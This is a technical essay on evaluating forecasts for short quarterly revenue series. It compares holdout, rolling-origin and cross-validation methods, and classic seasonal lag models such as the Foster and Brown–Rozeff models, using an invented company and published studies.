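The growth model is a special case because it uses nothing newer than the figure from four quarters earlier. A forecast made four quarters ahead differs from one made a quarter ahead only in its older growth estimate, and the five errors have an RMSE of 3.6. At a horizon of five quarters, the year-earlier figure is not yet known, so the forecaster has to forecast it too or use the figure from a year before that. Companies report revenue some weeks after the quarter ends, so a forecast made on the last day of a quarter cannot use that quarter's revenue.

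At longer horizons, one event can affect several forecast errors, just as it can affect several year-on-year changes. Even with the best possible forecasts, errors from forecasting h quarters ahead can be correlated up to h − 1 quarters apart. The five errors therefore contain much less information than five independent ones.

*Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a comparison of Google's TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 1,000 monthly series, had the same problem. Its forecasts covered 18 months from origins 12 months apart, so consecutive test windows shared six months. The study averaged the errors within each series and counted each series, rather than each window, as one independent observation, an approach that would leave a forecaster with a single company only one observation.

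### How little eight errors reveal

Suppose test errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a true MSE of τ². Each squared error then has a mean of τ² and a variance of 2τ⁴. Averaging m of them divides the variance by m, so

standard deviation of the test MSE = τ² × √(2/m)

With eight errors, the standard deviation of the measured MSE is half the true MSE. In 95% of such tests, the measured MSE falls between 0.27 and 2.19 times the true MSE. For the invented company, the expanding-window MSE of 11.6 is compatible with a true RMSE from 2.3 to 6.5 million dollars. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the true MSE would take 200 quarters, or 50 years.

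Extreme forecast errors are often more common than a normal distribution implies. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for such data, an MSE estimated from eight quarters has a standard deviation equal to the true MSE. Correlation between the errors usually makes the estimate even less precise.

Two models' errors over the same quarters tend to rise and fall together, which makes a comparison between them more precise than either MSE alone. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how much two test MSEs must differ to be significant at the 5% level. With ten independent normal errors from each model, one MSE has to be 3.18 times the other. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, a ratio of 1.69 is enough. Detecting a 20% reduction in MSE typically takes more than 100 test observations,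 and Ashley considers test periods much shorter than 40 observations unlikely to be adequate.

Ashley also describes two models of US wheat consumption tested over 16 quarters. One had a 19% lower MSE than the other, apparently a significant difference. Dropping one extreme quarter reduced the gap to 15%, which was no longer significant at the 5% level.

### Where to split

The expected-error formula for independent rows and normal predictors quantifies the trade-off between a longer test and a larger training set. For 20 usable rows and two predictors, the table shows how far the expected test MSE exceeds that of a model estimated on all 20 rows.

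| Test quarters | Training rows at first origin | Excess, single holdout | Excess, expanding window | Standard deviation of test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5% | 3% | 71% |
| 8 | 12 | 15% | 7% | 50% |
| 12 | 8 | 43% | 14% | 41% |

Re-estimating at each origin removes at least two-fifths of the excess, and about two-thirds with 12 test quarters. This supports Tashman's advice for individual series, which is to roll the origin, recalibrate the coefficients and use more than one test period. For a two-predictor model, the remaining excess is small compared with the noise even with 12 test quarters, so an early split is reasonable. An early split is much less reasonable for a larger model, because with four predictors and only eight training rows, the expected MSE is 2.5 times that of the same model estimated on 20 rows.

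The forecaster should choose the split before seeing the errors. The expanding-window growth model has an RMSE of 3.3 over the last 12 quarters, 3.7 over the last five, 2.9 over the last four and 1.3 over the last three. Someone who wanted the model to look good could start the test in the second quarter of year 6, just after a large miss.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often the freedom to choose the split produces a false positive. They used an expanding window to compare a benchmark regression with a larger one that adds useless predictors. A test at the 5% level should favour the larger model in 5% of samples. If the forecaster tries every split between 10% and 90% of the way through the data and reports the most favourable result, the rate rises to 15% with one useless predictor and nearly 22% with five.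 To keep the rate at 5% with one useless predictor, the forecaster can accept the larger model only if the smallest p-value (the probability, calculated for a single split, of getting a result at least as favourable by chance) is below 1.3%.

The false positives cluster at late splits, which leave a short test period. Searching only between 80% and 90% of the sample still produces a false positive more than 10% of the time. Tests with early splits are also better at detecting predictors that help.

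Hansen and Timmermann show the effect in monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds appeared to predict returns when the test began between the early 1950s and early 1970s, but not when it began earlier or later. The smallest p-value was 3.4%, but correcting for the search across start dates raised it above 10%. The dividend yield remained a significant predictor after the same correction.

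Searching over window sizes has a similar effect. In simulations with 200 observations, Rossi and Inoue found false positives in 17.5% to 25.3% of samples when the forecaster tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the best result. Trying only five sizes still produced false positives in more than 13% of samples.

Their remedy is to calculate the test statistic for every window between 15% and 85% of the sample, then compare either the largest value or the average with a threshold that allows for trying many windows. When neither model is a special case of the other, the threshold is 2.75 for the largest value and 1.74 for the average, compared with the usual 1.96. These tests can also detect evidence that a test with a single window misses. Applied to exchange rates, they supported economic models over a random walk more strongly than a test with one 120-month window did.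 The economic models' advantage tended to appear with shorter windows, which suggests that the relationships had changed over time.

Neither correction is easy to apply to 24 quarters. Hansen and Timmermann's figures are large-sample approximations, and the smallest sample in Rossi and Inoue's simulations had 50 observations. Fifteen per cent of 24 quarters is fewer than four, too few to estimate most regressions. With such a short record, a forecaster can do little more than choose one split and one window in advance and report how the errors change under other choices.

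### Whether to split at all

Some econometricians think that holding out data is usually a mistake when comparing regressions. Predictors are often significant over the full sample but fail to improve forecasts of held-out data. In *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, Inoue and Kilian (2002) point out that the held-out test may have missed a real effect because it had less data, whereas many researchers conclude that the full-sample result was overfitting.

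Their argument relies on the F test, which compares the sums of squared residuals with and without the extra predictors. The F test accounts for the improvement in fit that useless predictors produce by chance, so overfitting alone does not make it unreliable. It becomes unreliable when a forecaster searches through many predictors and reports the best one. A held-out test has the same weakness, because a forecaster who sees a disappointing result can try another predictor and run the test again.

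A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect. In Inoue and Kilian's large-sample calculations, full-sample tests had more power than held-out tests in every case they tried without a search over predictors. After a correction for searching over two predictors, the full-sample test for an effect in a known direction still had more power. The full-sample F test still had more power than tests on a single split, but sometimes had less than rolling evaluation.

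Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, extends the case to choosing among many models. AIC and the Schwarz information criterion (SIC) also estimate performance on new data, but they penalize the full-sample fit for each coefficient instead of holding out data. SIC replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per coefficient with the logarithm of the number of rows, which is 3.0 for 20 rows. If six noise predictors are added to a model with two, the larger model scores better on SIC only if its training MSE is at least 59% lower, almost the same threshold as with Sp. Diebold adds that holding out data makes the split point another choice to search over.

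Those who favour held-out tests worry that repeated searches lead to overfitting and that relationships change. Inoue and Kilian quote Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, who wrote in 1980 that a sound approach "must rely primarily on the out-of-sample forecasting performance". The two sides are partly answering different questions. Inoue and Kilian ask whether a predictor is related to the outcome at all, and say this differs from choosing the better forecasting model. A real but weak predictor can make forecasts worse, so a significant F test is not enough reason to include it. Criteria such as Sp, however, do address forecast error directly.

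Instability is a better reason to hold out recent data, because a forecaster needs to know whether a predictor still works. Inoue and Kilian reply that, in large samples, a full-sample F test will detect a predictor that worked for only part of the period, while a held-out test may miss it. But if card spending tracked revenue in years 2 to 4 and stopped doing so in year 5, the full-sample test might still find it significant, while a rolling test over years 5 and 6 would show the forecasts failing. Diebold also finds held-out errors useful for studying when and why one model did better, provided the forecaster uses the data as they stood at the time.

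Full-sample criteria also require a model with a countable number of coefficients and a fit that the forecaster can calculate. Analysts' forecasts, surveys and market prices have neither, so forecasters can compare a regression with a consensus only by their forecast errors. Diebold endorses using held-out errors for this comparison.

The argument for using the full sample is stronger when choosing between two small regressions on the same 20 rows. Eight test errors are too few to rank models whose true MSEs differ by 10% or 20%, and a criterion such as Sp at least uses every row. A rolling test is still worth running on the chosen model because it can show a large failure or a large advantage. For example, the seasonal naive forecast has an MSE more than six times that of the invented company's growth model, a large enough difference to see even in eight quarters.

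## Cross-validation when no quarters can be spared

A rolling test over years 5 and 6 produces eight errors from the invented company's 20 usable rows, whereas cross-validation produces an error for every row. In k-fold cross-validation, the forecaster divides the rows at random into k groups, called folds, estimates the model on all the folds but one, and predicts the rows in the fold left out. The forecaster repeats this for each fold, so every row is predicted once. With 20 rows and five folds, each model trains on 16 rows and predicts four. Leave-one-out cross-validation has as many folds as rows, so each of the 20 models trains on 19 rows and predicts the remaining one.

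For the growth model, the 20 year-on-year changes average 7.7 million. If the forecaster leaves out the last quarter of year 5, when growth was 13 million, the other 19 changes average 7.4 million, so the error for that quarter is 5.6 million. The RMSE over all 20 rows is 3.0 million. With least squares, the forecaster can calculate all 20 errors from one fitted model, because each leave-one-out error equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 minus the row's leverage.

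Leave-one-out cross-validation is attractive with only 20 rows. Under the new-row formula for independent rows, a regression with two predictors has an expected leave-one-out MSE 1% above that of a model trained on all 20 rows. For an expanding-window test on eight quarters, the gap is 7%. With 20 independent errors instead of eight, the standard deviation of the measured MSE falls from 50% of the true value to 32%. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) also attributes the method's popularity with small datasets to its use of nearly every sample for training.

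*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that many forecasting methods step through a series in order and have difficulty with the gaps left by omitted quarters. A regression on lags avoids this problem because each row contains its own lagged values.

### How later quarters flatter a model

The growth model's leave-one-out RMSE of 3.0 is lower than the 3.4 from the rolling test because it also covers earlier quarters, which were easier to predict. Over the last eight quarters alone, the leave-one-out RMSE is 3.5, so the use of later information does not explain the difference.

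Leave-one-out understates the error much more for a model that ignores a trend. Suppose the forecaster predicts each quarter's revenue from the average for the same season in the other years. For the first quarter of year 3, leave-one-out averages two lower figures from earlier years and three higher ones from later years, giving 117.6 million, close to the outcome of 112 million. A real forecast for the first quarter of year 6 would average five earlier figures, all lower than the outcome, and miss by 24.4 million. The model's RMSE is 15.9 under leave-one-out over all 24 quarters and 21.6 in a rolling test over years 5 and 6.

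Correlated errors have a similar effect. Overlapping year-on-year changes can have a correlation of 0.75 one quarter apart and 0.5 two quarters apart. If a model fits growth with a flexible curve through time, its prediction for a left-out quarter may be close to the average of the quarters on either side. That average has an expected squared error of 25% of the variance of growth. A forecaster at the time would not have had the later quarter, and the best linear forecast from the earlier one alone has an expected squared error of 44% of the variance.

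Structural change can make a leave-one-out test meaningless. Suppose a large contract begins in year 6, and the model includes a predictor that is 1 from then on and 0 before. When leave-one-out omits the first quarter of year 6, it estimates the contract's effect from the three quarters that follow, which a forecaster at the end of year 5 would not have had.

Validation can still mislead when the quarters are kept in order. *Macroeconomic Predictions using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a case where an economic crisis falls in the test period but not in the earlier validation period, so the forecaster tunes the model mainly for normal times. The paper's remedy is to draw validation points at random from within an expanding window. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that if a break comes after the data end, no split of the data will reveal it.

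### The case for ordinary k-fold

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argue in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that shuffling the rows is acceptable for purely autoregressive models, whose only predictors are lags of the series itself, provided the errors are uncorrelated. Once a row contains all the lags that matter, the only unexplained part of its outcome is its own error. If that error is uncorrelated with the errors in the training rows, those rows offer no obvious help in predicting it, even if some of them come later.

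The condition holds, for example, when the model contains a more appropriate model as a special case. A regression with four lags when two are enough still has uncorrelated errors. It may overfit, but cross-validation is good at detecting that. A regression with one lag when two are needed leaves part of the pattern in its errors, and cross-validation may then underestimate the error.

The argument also requires a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and correlations do not change over time. Revenue at a growing company is not stationary, though its year-on-year growth may be. The result does not cover a regression that includes card spending, because that regression is not purely autoregressive.

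Bergmeir and colleagues tested the idea on simulated series from three stationary processes. In the first, each value depends on the previous three. In the second, a moving average, each value combines the current random shock with the previous one. The third is a seasonal process fitted to monthly accidental deaths in the United States. They generated 1,000 series of 200 values from each process and compared each method's error estimate with the model's actual error on later data. K-fold cross-validation gave more accurate estimates than a holdout at the end of the series, provided the model was correctly specified. It also outperformed a variant that discards training rows close to the test rows.

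Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, object that this comparison favoured cross-validation because it averages errors over several folds, while the holdout had only one test period. They repeated the simulations with a rule-based model and added rolling tests. On the first process, the rolling tests ranked best and the single holdout worst. On the second, cross-validation ranked best and the rolling tests worst. On the third, the methods performed similarly. So part of cross-validation's advantage in the original simulations came from having more than one test period.

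Before trusting a k-fold result, the forecaster should check the residuals for correlation. Caceres and Hyndman, in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, the documentation for a function in the R programming language, describe an automatic check with the Ljung-Box test. For T residuals the test statistic is

Q = T(T + 2) × [r₁²/(T − 1) + r₂²/(T − 2) + … + r_h²/(T − h)]

where r₁ is the correlation between residuals one quarter apart, r₂ the correlation two quarters apart, and so on up to h quarters. A large Q means that the model underfits, in which case the cross-validated errors can be too low and the forecaster should not use them.

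The growth model fails this check. Its 20 residuals have correlations of 0.42, −0.22, −0.63, −0.52 and −0.08 at one to five quarters apart, which give a Q of 23.3, above the 5% threshold of 9.5. The correlation at four quarters is negative because a one-off good quarter raises growth this year and lowers it a year later. By Caceres and Hyndman's rule, the forecaster should discard the leave-one-out RMSE of 3.0, even though it looks plausible.

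Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. In simulations with 20 observations, Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, found that the false-positive rate was reasonable only when the number of lags tested, h, was at most about 5. The test's threshold depends on h minus the number of estimated coefficients. A regression with a constant and four lags has five coefficients, so at h = 5 no degrees of freedom remain. At h = 1, with no adjustment for coefficients, the test detects a correlation between neighbouring residuals at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 0.41.

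### Lusompa's objection

Suppose the residuals do pass. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that leave-one-out is still biased in general. Write each outcome as y_i = μ_i + ε_i, where μ_i is the predictable part and ε_i the error, and let m_i be the forecast from a model estimated without row i. The squared leave-one-out error is then

(y_i − m_i)² = ε_i² + 2(μ_i − m_i)ε_i + (μ_i − m_i)²

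Under standard assumptions, μ_i and ε_i are uncorrelated, so the expected value is

σ² + E(μ_i − m_i)² − 2E(m_i ε_i)

The forecaster wants to measure the first two terms, which are the unavoidable variance and the added error from misestimating the model. The third is zero for independent rows, because the left-out error does not affect a forecast built from the other rows. Earlier researchers, including Bergmeir and colleagues, in effect assume that it is also zero, or nearly zero, for time series with well-behaved errors.

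Lusompa's counterexample is the AR(1) process, in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new error:

y_i = ρ y_{i−1} + ε_i

The errors form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier errors were. They are therefore uncorrelated. The forecaster fits the correct model, leaves out row i and estimates ρ from the rest:

b = Σ y_{j−1} y_j / Σ y_{j−1}², summing over every row j except i

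The forecast for the left-out row is m_i = b × y_{i−1}. But row i + 1 is still in the training set, and its predictor is y_i, which contains ε_i. Its outcome contains ρε_i, the next outcome contains ρ²ε_i, and so on. The estimate b therefore depends on ε_i, so m_i is in general correlated with ε_i. The martingale condition does not prevent this, because it only rules out predicting ε_i from past values, and b also depends on later ones.

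A three-row example can be checked by hand. The series starts at 1, ρ is 0.5, and each error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first row is left out, and ρ is estimated from the other two. Averaged over the later errors, the estimate is 0.317 when the left-out error was +1 and 0.330 when it was −1. The two averages would be equal if the left-out error had no influence. The difference is tiny, but three rows from one process don't show how large it would be elsewhere.

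The last row is free of this bias because no rows come after it. The bias also vanishes in large samples, where b approaches a fixed value that no single error can change. In smaller samples, the bias can differ between candidate models, so it can change which one is selected. Lusompa refutes the claim that uncorrelated errors are enough to make cross-validation unbiased, but does not measure the size of the bias. Whether it matters with 20 rows therefore remains open, and simulations with 200 values cannot settle the question.

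### Leaving gaps around the test rows

Lusompa suggests block methods as a possible remedy. Blocked cross-validation does not shuffle the data, so each fold is a run of consecutive quarters. Most test quarters then have no close neighbours in the training set, but those at the edges of each block still do.

The h-block method of Burman, Chow and Nolan (1994) leaves out one test row and also deletes h rows on each side of it. Racine's hv-block method (2000) extends the test set to 2v + 1 consecutive rows. This leaves n − 2h − 2v − 1 training rows, and the test block moves forward one row at a time (Schnaubelt, 2019, *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*).

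For a model with four lags, h should be at least 4, because the left-out outcome is a predictor in each of the next four rows. Testing a single row in the middle of a 20-row sample then leaves 20 − 8 − 1 = 11 rows for training. Testing a row near either end removes fewer neighbours, so the average number of training rows is 12. The table shows how much the expected MSE rises for folds in the middle of the sample, again using the new-row formula. The percentages are increases relative to a model trained on all 20 rows.

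| Test rows | Gap on each side | Training rows | Excess, two predictors | Excess, four predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 19 | 1% | 2% |
| 4 | None | 16 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 19% | 45% |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 32% | 92% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 43% | 150% |

With four predictors, the gaps replace a possible bias of unknown size with a large known one, which makes every model look worse and penalises larger models most. The gaps also don't remove the dependence completely. In an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.5, about 6% of the left-out error still reaches the next training row's predictor after a four-quarter gap. With 20 rows, gaps are practical only for very small models.

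*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) presents a proof that every validation scheme trades off enough training data, full test coverage and respect for time order. Leave-one-out does not preserve time order. Rolling-origin evaluation does, but it never tests the earliest rows and trains its first models on few rows.

### Comparisons with holdouts

Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six selection procedures on simulated and real series, using four forecasting methods. They found no practical harm from the theoretical flaws of cross-validation, which selected models more robustly than a test on the last part of the series. They recommended blocked cross-validation as the standard.

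Later studies found that the best method depends on whether the series is stationary. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič compared 11 ways of estimating a model's error on 62 real series. Ordinary k-fold had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series and one of the worst on the 31 non-stationary ones, where holdouts did best. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error and holdouts to overestimate it. When the team enlarged the collection to 174 series, blocked cross-validation did best on the stationary ones and ordinary k-fold dropped to near the bottom. On the non-stationary ones, holdouts repeated over several periods were significantly better than any other method. Ordinary k-fold's poor result on non-stationary series has therefore held up better than its good result on stationary ones.

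*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* criticises this work for using models that did not account for trends and other changes. If the forecaster first removes a predictable trend and seasonal pattern, k-fold can work well on what remains. The paper recommends k-fold for short series, once the forecaster has dealt with non-stationarity and correlated residuals, and rolling tests for longer ones. This advice is sound for a steady trend, but it helps less when the forecaster has only six years of data from which to judge whether the trend is steady.

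Schnaubelt used simulated series to control the amount of change directly. When the coefficients drifted by around 10%, cross-validation often gave the least accurate error estimates of the schemes tested, but it was the most accurate when they stayed constant. Schnaubelt then repeated the comparison with a model that predicts which S&P 500 stocks will beat the median, using data from 1990 to 2015. Random cross-validation was again the least accurate, and it differed from time-ordered validation by about 10% of the error estimate.

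The main simulations used series of 10,000 values, and most of the 62 real series had more than 1,000. In a 20-quarter record, an inaccuracy of 10% would be small compared with the test's noise, which has a standard deviation of at least 32% of the true MSE. A strong trend or sudden break is a larger danger in a short record, because it can distort the estimate by much more than 10%.

### Choosing a model and estimating its error

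A validation method can estimate errors badly and still choose a good model. If it understates every model's error by 10%, for example, the ranking does not change. In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) tested how well ten methods choose among 50 candidate models on each of 3,111 series. The methods picked the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, against 2% for a random choice, but the model they chose was usually almost as good as the best one. The table gives the typical percentage by which the chosen model's RMSE exceeded the best model's.

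| Selection method | All series | 371 series with under 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| hv-blocked cross-validation | 0.30% | 1.28% |
| Ordinary k-fold | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Rolling test in blocks, expanding window | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Single holdout | 0.58% | 2.25% |

The first four methods are practically tied, and only the single holdout did noticeably worse. This suggests that, for choosing a model, using several test periods matters more than preserving time order. However, all the series had at least 500 values, and the losses were several times larger in the group of shorter series, so a forecaster with 20 rows should expect even larger losses.

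The invented company shows the same contrast. Leave-one-out gives an RMSE of 3.0 million for the growth model, 8.2 million for the seasonal naive forecast and 15.9 million for the seasonal average. The rolling test gives 3.4, 8.6 and 21.6 million. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but a manager who relied on leave-one-out would badly underestimate the seasonal average's errors.

Cross-validation is also unreliable for choosing between models when it underestimates some models' errors more than others'. A flexible curve through time gains more from training on quarters after the omitted one than a regression on lag 4 does, so leave-one-out would favour the curve. Leave-one-out also lowers the average of the remaining rows when it omits a high outcome and raises it when it omits a low one, so predictions close to the average tend to move in the opposite direction to the outcomes.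 According to *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, this favours models with weaker regularization, meaning less restraint on the size of their coefficients.

A forecaster can use cross-validation to choose a model and a time-ordered test to estimate its error. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) selects each model's settings within the training data, using k-fold cross-validation or a time-ordered alternative, then compares the models on forecasts of later months. With 20 quarterly rows, the forecaster could run leave-one-out on the 12 rows known at the end of year 4 to choose the number of lags, forecast the next quarter, and repeat the whole procedure at each later origin. The eight resulting errors then include the extra error from sometimes choosing the wrong model.

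## What quarterly lags add and what they cost

Forecasters usually start with two candidate lags for a quarterly series. Lag 1, the previous quarter, captures momentum, because a company that has just gained customers still has most of them three months later. Lag 4, the same quarter a year earlier, captures seasonality. Together they often account for most of what a series' own past can predict, but each lag adds a coefficient to estimate and may also reduce the number of usable rows.

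### Mistaking the season for growth

A forecaster who leaves out lag 4 can easily mistake seasonality for growth. The invented company's quarterly revenue in year 5 was 124, 133, 129 and 163 million. A straight line fitted to these figures rises by 11.3 million a quarter, mostly because of the holiday quarter. It gives a forecast of 165.5 million for the first quarter of year 6, but actual revenue was 137 million. Three quarters later, the latest four figures begin with a holiday quarter instead of ending with one. A line fitted to them falls by 7.9 million a quarter and gives a forecast of 124 million for the next holiday quarter, which is 46 million too low.

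A regression on lag 1 alone also fails, with an RMSE of 26.7 million over years 5 and 6, compared with 21.7 million for the naive forecast. Its coefficient, estimated on years 2 to 4, is −0.15 because a slack quarter always comes right after the best quarter of the year.

*Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (2026) uses an artificial series that repeats 5, 5, 5, 10 every year to show why the lags should include the seasonal one. With only lags 1 and 2, two 5s in a row could be followed by either a 5 or a 10. The paper also tested regression trees, which sort rows into groups and forecast each group's average, on 24,000 quarterly series from the M4 forecasting competition. The trees were most accurate with lags 1 to 4, but statistical models beat them.

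### Lag 4, quarter dummies or year-on-year growth

The most direct remedy is to add lag 4 as a predictor and estimate its coefficient. An alternative is to add quarter dummies, each of which equals 1 in one quarter of the year and 0 in the others. Three dummies are enough because the intercept covers the remaining quarter, so a model with a straight-line trend has five coefficients. The forecaster can also predict the year-on-year change, as the growth model does, which fixes the coefficient on lag 4 at 1.

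The table compares these treatments for the invented company. Each model uses coefficients estimated at the end of year 4 and forecasts one quarter ahead from the latest revenue.

| Model | Coefficients | Quarters lost | Training rows | RMSE, years 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-on-year change, constant | 1 | 4 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Lag 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Lags 1 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Year-on-year change and its own lag | 2 | 5 | 11 | 2.9 |
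| Lags 1, 4 and 5 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Quarter dummies and trend | 5 | 0 | 16 | 3.0 |

Dummies lose no rows and work well when the seasonal pattern is constant. Suppose revenue is a constant seasonal pattern plus a steady trend plus independent errors with variance σ². A model with dummies and a trend, estimated on 16 quarters, has an expected squared error of 1.56σ² over the following year, compared with 2.22σ² for the year-on-year model. The year-on-year model does worse because it carries last year's chance deviation forward in full, while each dummy averages over four years.

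The ranking can reverse if the level of revenue shifts. When the company wins a large customer, for example, the year-on-year forecast catches up after four quarters, but the dummies still average in the years before the change. The dummies also add the same amount for the holidays every year, although the company's jump from the third quarter to the fourth grew from 28 million in year 1 to 34 million in year 6. Taking logarithms of revenue would turn the jump into a roughly constant percentage.

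Adding lag 1 to a model with lag 4 does not improve the forecasts here, and lag 1's estimated coefficient is −0.003. The company does have some momentum, but a single coefficient on lag 1 cannot separate it from seasonality. Last quarter's revenue may be high because business is good or because the quarter included December. Comparing last quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes the seasonal effect, but this requires lag 5.

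### The Foster and Brown–Rozeff models

Accounting researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s because they needed an expected figure to judge whether a company's earnings were a surprise. According to *Post-earnings announcement drift*, a chapter of an online accounting textbook, Foster (1977) compared six models of quarterly sales, expenses and net income at 69 companies. The fifth is now known as the Foster model:

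expected Q(t) = Q(t−4) + φ × [Q(t−1) − Q(t−5)] + δ

Q(t) is the figure for quarter t, δ is a constant growth term, and φ is the share of last quarter's year-on-year change that carries over. For the invented company at the end of year 4, φ is 0.28 and δ is 5.4 million. Revenue in the last quarter of year 5 was 13 million higher than a year earlier, so the forecast for the next quarter is 124 + 0.28 × 13 + 5.4, or about 133 million. Actual revenue was 137 million, and the growth model's forecast was 131.5 million.

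Over all eight test quarters, the growth model's MSE is 1.3 times the Foster model's. With only eight errors, that gap is too small to establish a difference between the models. The textbook chapter also fits an unconstrained version with separate coefficients on lags 1, 4 and 5. For the invented company, the two extra coefficients cancel the improvement.

Brown and Rozeff (1979), in *Univariate Time-Series Models of Quarterly Accounting Earnings per Share*, proposed a model that drops the constant and adds a correction for last year's surprise:

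expected Q(t) = Q(t−4) + φ × [Q(t−1) − Q(t−5)] − θ × e(t−4)

Here e(t−4) is the error in the model's forecast for the same quarter a year earlier. If revenue beat that forecast by 10 million and θ is 0.6, this term lowers the new forecast by 6 million, on the assumption that much of the surprise was a one-off. The growth model has no such correction, which helps explain why its residuals four quarters apart had a correlation of −0.52.

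Setting φ and θ to 0 gives the seasonal naive forecast. Setting both to 1 gives a random walk with fixed seasonal steps, in which this quarter's forecast is last quarter's figure plus the usual change between those two quarters. Estimates typically fall between 0 and 1. *A Note On Earnings Forecast Source Superiority*, by Pagach, Chaney and Branson, reports median values of about 0.5 for φ and 0.6 for θ for small US companies in 1988. Analysts' forecasts were closer to actual earnings than the model's forecasts 65% of the time.

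### How accurate the classic models are

*Time-Series Models Forecasting Performance in the Baltic Stock Market* (Grigaliūnienė, 2013) collects mean absolute percentage errors for quarterly earnings forecasts from three earlier studies. Drift is a constant term for average growth. The Griffin–Watts model corrects for both the latest forecast error and the error from the same quarter a year earlier.

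| Model | Foster (1977) | Bathke and Lorek (1984) | Lorek and Willinger (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 28.7% | – | – |
| Seasonal naive with drift | 28.3% | 40.4% | 59.4% |
| Naive with drift | 34.6% | 42.1% | 55.5% |
| Foster | 25.8% | 39.8% | 57.6% |
| Brown–Rozeff | – | 36.9% | 56.3% |
| Griffin–Watts | – | 39.7% | 56.2% |

The older studies favour the seasonal models with momentum, but in the newest one the naive forecast with drift has the lowest error. Grigaliūnienė's own test, on 40 Baltic companies from 2000 to 2009, also favoured naive models. Lorek, in *A critical assessment of the time-series literature in accounting*, notes that researchers identified the classic models on fairly small samples dominated by "old economy" firms, and questions how well those models still describe the data. These percentages are all for earnings, which can be close to zero. Revenue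 is usually much easier to forecast in percentage terms.

Seasonal terms make forecasts less accurate when a company's earnings are not seasonal. Bathke, Lorek and Willinger (2005), in *Modeling of Nonseasonal Quarterly Earnings Data*, classified 296 of 831 companies as non-seasonal because the correlations of their earnings changes at 4, 8 and 12 quarters were all small. Over the next ten years, the median error for these companies was 34.4% with the naive forecast, 42.0% with the Brown–Rozeff model and 47.8% with a regression on lag 1.

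A company's earnings can stop being seasonal when it diversifies. *Long-Term Earnings Forecast Models for Nonseasonal Firms* gives the example of a toy maker that adds products for the spring. *Statistically based quarterly earnings expectation models for nonseasonal firms* reports that the share of firms with non-seasonal earnings was 12% in a 1984 study and 36% in the newest sample. The test for seasonality used 40 quarters of earnings. With 24 quarters, what the company sells is probably better evidence of seasonality than the test.

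Part of the seasonal pattern in earnings comes from accounting. The naive forecast did worst in first quarters, with a median error of 44.9% against 38.1% for Brown–Rozeff. Bathke and colleagues suggest that fourth-quarter earnings, which the naive forecast repeats for the first quarter, are distorted when companies reconcile their quarterly estimates with the annual accounts. *The Fourth Quarter Earnings Effect* supports this idea with an estimate that a company in its fourth fiscal quarter has lower earnings than an industry peer for which the same months are the second quarter.

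Newer studies with thousands of companies suggest that the number of coefficients matters as much as the choice of lags. In *Forecasting Company Fundamentals*, Divo, Endress and colleagues (2024) used 16 to 55 quarters of history to forecast five financial items for 2,527 companies over the following four quarters. They removed most of the seasonality by averaging income and cash-flow items over twelve months. Repeating the latest value gave an MSE of 0.438 on standardized data. Models fitted separately to each company had an MSE of 0.746 with one lag of the series and one lagged error, and 1.414 with four of each. A neural network trained on many companies at once had the lowest MSE, 0.378.

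*Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (Johnson, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts 78 items 1 to 20 quarters ahead from 12 quarters of history. It scores each method by the share of the variation in changes that the method explains. The seasonal naive forecast scored −4.1%, worse than assuming the average change, because it misses the tendency of unusual values to drift back to normal. A regression on the latest value, with coefficients estimated across all companies, scored 18.3%, and the best model scored 28.9%. These averages include balance-sheet items with little seasonality and horizons of up to five years, so they do not show that lag 4 is useless for forecasting next quarter's retail revenue. The results suggest that a forecaster with one short record could borrow a coefficient from similar companies instead of estimating it.

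### Why year-on-year growth rates are correlated

If a company's quarterly changes are independent apart from a fixed seasonal pattern, neighbouring year-on-year changes have a correlation of 0.75, because they share three of their four quarterly changes. The Foster model would then have a φ of 0.75, even though the company's past would help predict its next quarterly change only through the seasonal pattern.

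That φ still improves the forecast because it is a proxy for the latest level of revenue. If each quarterly change has variance σ², the expected squared error is 4σ² for the seasonal naive forecast with the correct drift, 1.75σ² for the Foster model, and σ², the minimum, for the random walk with fixed seasonal steps. These figures ignore the error from estimating coefficients.

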